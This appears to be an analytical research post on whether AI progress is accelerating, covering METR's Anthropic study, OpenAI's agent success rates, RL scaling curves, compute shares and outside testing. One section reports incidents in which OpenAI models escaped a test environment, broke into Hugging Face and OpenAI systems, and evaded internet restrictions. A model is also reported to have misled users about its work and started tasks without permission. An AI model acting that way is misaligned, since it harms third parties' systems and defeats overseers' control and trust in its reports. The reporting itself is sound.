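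Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses figures OpenAI published on how well its base models predict text. The figures show little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. This supports the first part of Kourabi and Patel's account, in which OpenAI improved its models mainly through post-training. The measurements are imperfect because OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text and the models divide text into tokens differently.

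METR's finding about computation addresses only part of the objection. A company can move computation from pretraining to RL without increasing the total any faster, and that move alone could speed up progress. METR saw how Anthropic divided its training computation, so it may have been able to test this, but readers can't see those figures. METR also accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when nostalgebraist places the break.

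METR's explanation therefore requires that something else caused much of the speed-up at first, and that AI assistance then grew until it accounted for most of it. This is possible, because better models arrived throughout 2026 and staff used them more. But if the first cause was a lasting change such as large-scale RL, it should still be contributing, which is hard to reconcile with AI accounting for 80% of the total increase. A single change in training method would more simply explain a trend that suddenly steepened and then held steady.

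nostalgebraist's explanation has a gap too. Anthropic had sold a model with extended reasoning since Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so the argument requires the company to have expanded its RL enough to change the trend only much later that year. It also has to explain any further acceleration in 2026, which the arrival of one method would not produce by itself. METR reports signs of this in some measures but can't publish most of the evidence. The observed break is probably a combination of the two causes, and the public data gives little basis for saying that AI accounts for most of it.

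Revenue is similarly ambiguous evidence of acceleration. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026. Some of that growth may have come at OpenAI's expense. As with benchmark scores, one company catching up can look like an acceleration of the whole field.

### Slower gains on real research tasks

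Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google suggests slower progress on ordinary work than benchmarks imply. He says benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier, even in computer science. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle internally at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend. It also fell well short of the very rapid progress forecast in *AI 2027*. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail.

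OpenAI's own account is more positive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the share of research tasks that its agents completed by themselves.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures support Naam's view of how much agents can do. In October, OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, although METR had measured a 50% success rate for a model released in February on tasks that take a person about 12 hours. METR's test tasks are clearly much easier for models than research work that takes a person equally long.

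The figures on the speed of improvement are less favourable to him. By October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of task they could complete around 23% of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original long-run trend.

Progress may have been slow at high success rates and fast at low ones. If we assume that the log odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time the length of a task doubles, and treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, then the length of task that agents complete 35% of the time rose from roughly 1.6 hours to 5.7 hours. The length they complete 80% of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are only an illustration, because they extrapolate far beyond the measured success rates, but they agree with Naam's observation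 that reliable performance has improved slowly.

Changes in the tasks could also hide some improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which would lower the measured success rate. OpenAI's researchers did use their agents more, with the median researcher's daily use reaching $2,400 at public prices in October, up 62% in a month.

An average success rate is weak evidence of how much faster the whole research process moves. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. If monitoring takes almost no time but people still have to write the difficult code, that code will take up a growing share of the time. METR's finding is consistent with this because it covers well-specified tasks. Legal advice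 and patient care are more like the messy work that Naam describes, so neither the ECI nor AECI can show whether progress in those fields has doubled.

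## Can the pace be kept up?

RL will probably keep improving models for at least another year, but the pace may be harder to maintain. Since 2024 the largest laboratories have increased their RL computing power partly by taking it from pretraining, a cheap method that is now nearly used up. Each run also yields smaller gains as it goes on, and in 2026 safety problems interrupted training at OpenAI and Anthropic.

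### Where an RL run levels off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that a model's success rate during RL follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the success rate the run would approach with unlimited computing. C_mid is the amount of computing needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

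The table applies the formula to an invented model that starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its midpoint after 4,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Success rate if B = 1 | Success rate if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28% | 22% |
| 4,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 16,000 | 52% | 58% |
| 64,000 | 58% | 60% |

Each row uses four times as much computing as the one above. With B = 2, the first two increases add about 18 points each and the third adds only 2.

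Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 steps, they measured its success rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. The whole run took about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's training, on newer chips.

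A developer can use such fits to compare methods without running each one to its limit. Comparing only early results can mislead. In these experiments, small batches of problems looked better at first but levelled off at a lower success rate than large ones.

The ceiling applies to one model and one set of training data, and a developer can raise it. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision lifted the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the method. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early training but raised the ceiling. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. By contrast, asynchronous training mostly got the model to the same ceiling sooner.

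Some of these improvements can be made only once. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time. The ceiling barely moved, even when they removed the precision fix. So a laboratory that already has a good recipe probably has less to gain from adjusting it further. It can still move to a larger base model or find new tasks, but both cost more than letting the old run continue.

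A more recent study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that developers will find it hard to tell in advance when improvement will level off. It compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler rule, in which every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data very well, because the levelling-off usually appears only late in training, long after most researchers would have run out of computing power.

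With B = 1, the invented model gains 12 points from each of the first two increases, exactly as the simpler rule predicts. If a developer stopped at 16,000 GPU-hours, the rule would predict 58% and the curve 56% after twice as much training, which would be hard to tell apart. After four times as much, the predictions would be 64% and 58%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that predictions were highly reliable up to twice the computing in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues also tested only a doubling.

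Neither study establishes what happens in law or medicine. Khatri and colleagues left long tasks with many steps to future work. And where a judge model scores answers against a rubric, the curve would track the judge's score. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such scores can keep rising while the answers get worse.

### Does RL need 10,000 times more computing?

Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, is more pessimistic about RL. A developer can get better answers by training a model longer or by letting it reason longer each time someone uses it, which is called scaling inference. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the two using charts OpenAI published when it announced o1.

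On the AIME mathematics competition, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more RL training computing raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that a tenfold increase in RL computing raises the score roughly half as much as a tenfold increase in inference. Matching 100 times more inference (two tenfold increases) would therefore take four tenfold increases in RL computing, or 10,000 times more. This estimate is sensitive to small differences in the charts. If 100 times more RL computing raised the score by exactly 33 points, the estimate would fall to about 4,300 times.

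RL could grow by such large factors at first because it started from a very low base. Ord expects that growth to become impractical soon, leaving longer reasoning as the main source of further gains. That would be expensive, because a developer pays for training once but for reasoning with every answer. If an answer costs 2 cents, 100 times more reasoning raises the bill for a million answers from $20,000 to $2 million.

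In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that RL helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, and that this adds to the cost of every use. But it expects that cost to fall quickly. It roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold each year, which would cancel out a 100-fold increase in two to three years. It adds that the decline could slow because very small models may never manage general agentic work, however developers train them.

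The reply also gives reasons to doubt the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, and the charts had few points from which to estimate a slope. Better algorithms can also change the slope, and ScaleRL's was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. If OpenAI doubled its slope, RL would need two tenfold increases in compute instead of four, and Ord's 10,000 would fall to 100. However, OpenAI may already have been using something better than GRPO, and the ScaleRL experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's training runs.

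The comparison doesn't apply to some tasks. Epoch AI points out that RL lets models do tasks they couldn't have done before with any amount of inference, including many of METR's longer ones.

Ord's ratio is too uncertain to use in a forecast because it comes mainly from early reasoning models and one kind of mathematics problem. His point about the low base is much more certain because it depends only on how much compute RL already uses.

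### A shift that can happen only once

SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training grew from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. That shift alone gave post-training 11 times as much computing. Moving all the rest to post-training would give it at most 1.8 times as much as it has now (100/55), and the companies need some of that computing for other work. Pretraining has only 7% left, so moving all of it would expand post-training by just 13%.

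Spread over 11 quarters, the increase in post-training's share of total computing works out to about 2.4-fold a year. OpenAI's total computing grew about 4.4-fold between 2024 and 2025. At that rate, post-training computing would have grown about 10.5-fold a year while its share was rising (4.4 × 2.4), and would grow 4.4-fold a year once the share stopped rising.

How much this slows progress depends on how much models gain from more RL. The next table uses the simpler rule, in which each tenfold increase in RL brings the same gain, and starts from growth of 10.5-fold a year.

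| Yearly growth in total computing after the shift | Time for post-training computing to grow another 11-fold | Yearly gain from RL computing, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4-fold | 19 months | 63% |
| 3-fold | 26 months | 47% |
| 2-fold | 42 months | 29% |

These figures are rough because they combine one company's total with two companies' shares. They suggest that the end of the shift would cut the gains from extra RL computing by more than a third, even if laboratories kept buying chips as fast as before. The gains would shrink further if a run was also close to its ceiling.

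Laboratories can't keep increasing their spending on computing at that rate for long. If Anthropic's spending quadrupled each year for two more years, it would rise from nearly $10 billion a quarter to nearly $160 billion.

Better methods could make up the difference. To replace the shift in full, developers would have to make RL about 2.4 times as efficient every year, on top of the gains they were already making. Epoch AI thinks much of the past improvement came from better and more varied tasks, so the supply of good tasks may matter as much as new algorithms. Khatri and colleagues scaled up their training by repeating the same problems, which stops helping once the model solves most of them.

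AI systems might also speed up the search for better methods. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this process into three steps: better models do more research work, this work increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks recent progress at Anthropic makes the first step look much stronger than he had believed.

The second step is less certain, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Davidson argues that Anthropic's speed-up shows extra labour can bring large gains even when computing power is scarce. But a shortage could still limit those gains later.

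METR's estimates imply that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI, so work that once took ten weeks takes six. Suppose that AI can't shorten the time spent waiting for experiments. If waiting took up five of the original ten weeks, AI can at most double the original speed, and it has already saved four of the five weeks it could save. If waiting took up only one week, the limit is ten times the original speed. The estimated speedup so far is consistent with both cases.

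On the third step, Davidson counts the gains from RL as evidence that a given amount of effort now produces more progress. But some of that extra progress probably came from moving computing into RL, which laboratories can't do again. He also says some useful algorithms might work only at larger scales of training. In that case, even a very capable AI researcher would have to wait for more chips.

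### Pauses and shelved models

Laboratories may also choose to slow down. In July 2026, OpenAI models got past the limits of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report from Стандарт, OpenAI then paused RL training for two weeks on models intended for release, to strengthen its security and monitoring. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, restarted its largest planned RL run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

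A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Research at the company did not stop. Its researchers' use of agents rose sharply in October, though those agents may have run on less capable models.

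OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but decided against it because of safety concerns. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the model wrote better than its predecessors and completed more steps of a task without help. But it misled users more often about what it had and hadn't done. It sometimes started work without asking permission, and tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not fully meet the company's standard.

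The September training pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI planned to train Astra's base model with more RL to make new models in the GPT-6 series, and to investigate what had caused the problems. OpenAI therefore lost time and perhaps a post-training run because of the decision, but it didn't have to repeat pretraining.

Anthropic also slowed some of its work. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. This was narrower than OpenAI's September pause because it affected particular kinds of training task.

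So far these interruptions look small next to the growth in computing. Two weeks is about 4% of a year. If monitoring adds about 20% to the computation being monitored, as OpenAI estimates, a fixed number of chips can do 83% as much training as before (100/120). If total computing grows 4.4-fold a year, about six weeks of growth makes up for that loss.

Problems like those of GPT-6.1 Astra could cost more. If RL that makes a model better at long tasks also makes it more likely to exceed its permissions, a developer may have to retrain it, retest it and possibly reject it again. More chips would help with the retraining, but wouldn't necessarily help find the cause.

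### Can outside testers keep up?

During the 11 weeks METR spent inside Anthropic, the company launched four models: Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. METR was studying the speed of research, not testing each release, but the launches show how quickly an outside assessment can go out of date. According to Zvi, METR then had to submit a report of about 100 pages for Anthropic to redact.

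Testing takes up a larger share of the development cycle as the cycle gets shorter. An 11-week assessment is 21% of a 12-month cycle and 42% of a six-month one. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, worries that each faster cycle leaves less time to establish that a model is safe before it helps build the next one.

Testers' tools are falling behind as well. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study, that the abilities most useful for AI research were getting harder to measure. This is partly because longer tests need more human work. To time three people on each of 100 tasks lasting 40 hours, a tester would need 12,000 hours of skilled labour, and doubling the length of the tasks would double that. The study also covered only public models, while Anthropic had stronger ones that it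 hadn't released.

Better access could save some time. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that more access gives reviewers a clearer picture. Anthropic has separately committed to having outside evaluators work within the company. These evaluators could start examining a model during training, when a problem is cheaper to fix. But they would still need tests hard enough to find the model's limits, and Anthropic's redactions show that outsiders may be unable to publish their best evidence.

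For now, testers can detect some serious problems in time to affect a release, but they aren't keeping up with everything the laboratories build. Testing could slow development if a laboratory required outside approval before using a new model in its own research. Otherwise, development can continue while testing falls further behind.

### METR's search for bottlenecks

METR also looked for technical obstacles that might stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithmic improvements, computing for training or experiments, or data. Because it saw no strong diminishing returns either, it regards even faster progress as a significant risk.

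This is some evidence against a sudden halt when the shift to RL ends, since METR saw how Anthropic divided its training compute. It doesn't rule out the slower growth that the shares imply. It also covers only one very well-funded company, and mainly tasks that are easy to specify. A shortage of good data could still hold up training in law or medicine, even if Anthropic had plenty for coding.

Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. METR has little confidence in the conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study, each time after it received more detailed information.
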